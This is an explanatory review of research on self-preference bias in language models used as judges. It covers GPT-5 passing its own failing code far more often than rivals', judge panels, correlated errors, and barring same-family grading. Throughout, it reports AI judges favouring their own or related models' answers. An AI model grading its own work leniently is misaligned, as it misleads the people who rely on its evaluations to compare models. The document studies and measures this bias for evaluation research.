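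GPT-5 had both the highest accuracy of the 12 judges and by far the highest ratio. Both can be true because the ratio measures how unevenly a judge's wrong passes are spread, not how many there are. Suppose two judges each check 100 criteria on their own answers and 900 on other models' answers. Each judge's own answers fail 10 criteria, and the other models' answers fail 200. Neither judge ever fails an answer that should pass.

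| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own failures wrongly passed | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Others' failures wrongly passed | 4 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Ratio | 20 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 87.4% |
| Score for its own answers (correct score: 90%) | 94% | 96% |
| Score for others' answers (correct score: 78%) | 78% | 91% |

The strict judge makes only eight mistakes, but half of them are about its own answers. It inflates its lead over the other models from 12 points to 16. The lenient judge has no self-preference by this measure, but it shrinks the lead to 5 points, so it distorts the comparison more.

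The same is true of the real judges. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, which raised its pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Its wrong passes raised unrelated models' pass rates by an average of 0.4 points. Llama 4 Scout's ratio was only 1.2, but its wrong passes added 40 points to its own pass rate and an average of 15 to those of unrelated models. Its own code had failed about half the tests, so there were many more failures it could wrongly pass. Neither these figures nor the ratio counts working code that a judge wrongly failed, which is how Qwen 3 235B could have the lowest ratio and an accuracy of only 65%.

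A judge's ratio can therefore rise as its grading improves. When Pombal and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

GPT-5's high ratio could also arise without self-preference, because a strong programmer's remaining bugs are likely to be subtle and any judge might miss them. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5's code and a rival's code had failed. On the 209 tests shared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5.5 times as often as Claude's. On the 247 shared with Qwen 3 235B, it wrongly passed its own code 12 times as often as Qwen's. The samples are small and the confidence intervals wide, but both lower bounds are above 3. Difficulty therefore explains some of the ratio of 20, but probably not all of it. Two programs can still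 fail the same test because of bugs that are not equally easy to spot, and GPT-5 may repeat its own mistakes when grading.

### Separate criteria compared with picking a winner

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open models compare whole answers in pairs, in both orders. Self-preference was significantly stronger than with separate criteria. They suggest that a judge recognizes its own answer more easily when comparing it directly with another model's. They left out GPT-5 and the Claude models to save money, so this comparison doesn't show whether judging in pairs makes the most accurate judges more biased.

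Pass-or-fail criteria also did no better than asking the judge for one overall score, the fraction of instructions the answer followed. So the advantage may come from grading answers one at a time, not from splitting the grade into criteria.

The errors that remain with pass-or-fail criteria are usually mild. When a judge overrated its own answer against a better one, it scored the two as tied in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge, and scored its own higher in the rest. Two answers often tie on IFEval because the pass counts are small.

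Criteria that ask for a score instead of a pass or fail seem to offer little protection against self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other qualities before ranking the answers, and still showed a self-preference of 1.22 places. On a sample of 100 questions without these criteria, it was 1.26 places. A judge's self-preference can also appear in its ranking but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.2 places higher, which can happen when a judge marks its own answers severely and the others even more so.

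### A panel of five families

Pombal and colleagues formed the panel from the largest judge in each family and decided each criterion by majority vote. The table compares each member's ratio when it judged alone with the panel's ratio for that member's answers.

| Member | IFEval: alone | IFEval: panel | LiveCodeBench: alone | LiveCodeBench: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
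| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

On IFEval, the panel was at least as accurate as each of its members, and most of the ratios moved towards 1, though none of the five changes was statistically significant by itself. On LiveCodeBench, four of the five ratios fell significantly.

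The panel still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5's self-preference can't fully explain this, because a majority needs three votes and GPT-5 has one, so at least two other judges must have missed each of those bugs. The panel's ratios for Gemma and Llama were 0.41 and 0.48, probably because their failures are easy to spot. A panel's ratio therefore depends on both any remaining favouritism and how hard each model's mistakes are to spot.

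Pombal and colleagues also examined all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but their analysis doesn't support their conclusion that including accurate judges does most to reduce self-preference. It predicts the average of the members' separate ratios, not the ratio of their joint vote, and panels with more accurate members had higher averages.

### Why more judges add little accuracy

A panel dilutes one member's favouritism even if all its members make the same mistakes. To become more accurate, it needs members that make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different they are, using nine judges from seven families. The judges decided how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries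 about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

On one of Kohli's three datasets, the panel was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 84.2% of the time. On another, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair, because the best member is known only after checking the answers. The average member of the second panel scored about 67.5%, so someone with no way to choose a judge would have done better with the panel. Kohli points out that the 2024 study by Verga and colleagues that proposed such panels compared them with the average judge, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

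Newer and stronger judges share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, even though the models come from three different companies. The three models' majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 92% for the average member. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of paired answers, the vote was right on only 68%, below the average member's 71%. A panel of six leading models and five weaker open ones scored 71.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 91.5% on RewardBench.

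Repeated votes from a single model help least, and they can't dilute its self-preference. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised a small Qwen judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Medical answers with no answer key

Results on HealthBench show how far self-preference might move a published score. Pombal and colleagues subtracted a reference score from each judge's score for each model, then removed the judge's general severity. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points out of 100, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none.

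The reference score can itself be wrong, because it comes from the majority vote of five of the models. The members that Pombal and colleagues checked scored only 0.61 to 0.68 on HealthBench's own test of judges, where 1 is perfect. If GPT-5 correctly gave its own answer credit that most of the panel wrongly withheld, the method would count this as bias. The method can also hide bias, because GPT-OSS-120B is on the panel and may share GPT-5's preferences. Removing it raised GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench from 1.54 to 1.67.

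The 11-point figure comes from Gemma 3 4B, the judge that agreed least with the reference. It also overrated Gemma 3 12B by 8.5 points and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5, so it may simply have been poor at telling good medical answers from bad ones. GPT-5's 4.6 points are more worrying, because few people would choose a model as small as Gemma 3 4B to grade medical advice.

### Never letting a model grade its own family

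A simpler rule is to bar each judge from grading its own answers and those of related models. This removes self-preference completely, whatever its cause. The rule has to cover related models because Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favour answers written by other models in their family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 also favoured GPT-OSS-120B, though Pombal and colleagues' figures are inconsistent about how much. One analysis implies that GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22% of that model's failures and another implies about 7%, both far above the 1.9% for unrelated models.

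The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer help beyond what the user asked for, GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6 was. *VoxMem* (2026), a memory test for models that process speech, found that a Gemini judge favoured Gemini models by 0.88 points compared with a GPT judge. The overall ranking stayed the same, but the order of the top three models means little because they were within 0.9 points of one another.

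*User as Code* (2026), which compares memory systems for AI assistants, found that changing the judge did not change the rankings. This is weak evidence against the rule, because every system used the same Gemini model to write its answers, so a Gemini judge could not favor its own model family over another.

Barring the most accurate judge from grading related models leaves them to a less accurate one. Suppose GPT-5 grades LiveCodeBench except for the two OpenAI models, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades. If Claude wrongly passes GPT-5's failures at its usual rate for unrelated models, 17% of them pass instead of 38%. But GPT-5 still grades most of the other models and passes only 1.9% of their failures. GPT-5's failures would therefore still pass about nine times as often, now because its grader is more lenient. Having Claude grade all the models unrelated to it would remove that mismatch but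 pass about 17% of their failures.

A panel that drops a different member for each family has a milder version of this problem. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, rescored models without the judge from their own company. Scores fell further when the missing judge was lenient. After accounting for this, the study found no sign that any model had benefited from a judge of its own family. In that case, dropping same-family judges would have made scores harder to compare without removing any measurable bias.

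### Pairs of equal quality and five separate questions

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measure self-preference without an answer key. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers count as equal if their average scores are within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. Its bias is

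$$\beta=\rho_{\text{own}}-\rho_{\text{others}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is how often it picked its own answer both times. For $\rho_{\text{others}}$, the judge compares two equally good answers by other models, one of them named in advance as the target, and the figure is how often it picks the target both times.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had a bias close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −23 points.

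Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so when a judge is consistent, one of the two possible targets wins, whatever the judge likes. The baseline is therefore about half the judge's consistency rate. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The baseline does help to interpret the result for Llama 3.2 3B, whose bias was almost exactly zero. Its baseline of 0.7% implies that it kept its verdict on only about 1.4% of pairs after the answers were swapped, so its near-zero bias reflects an inability to choose more than fairness.

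Yang and colleagues try to reduce the bias by asking the judge which answer is better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before it gives a verdict. Across four models with a strong preference for their own answers, the average bias fell by 31.5%. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three can have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Yang and colleagues describe the verdict as a majority vote over the five questions, but they prompt the judge to decide on overall quality and output a single letter, so there is no evidence that it answered the five questions.

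The effect on accuracy is unclear. Yang and colleagues write that the judges remained about as good at spotting the better answer, but give no figures. They tested each of the four judges on 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Before the change, the judges picked the higher-scoring answer in 78% to 87% of pairs. With so few pairs, a loss of several percentage points could be mistaken for chance variation. The scores came from GPT-5 and Gemini, so even a precise result would measure agreement with those two models rather than whether the judges were correct.
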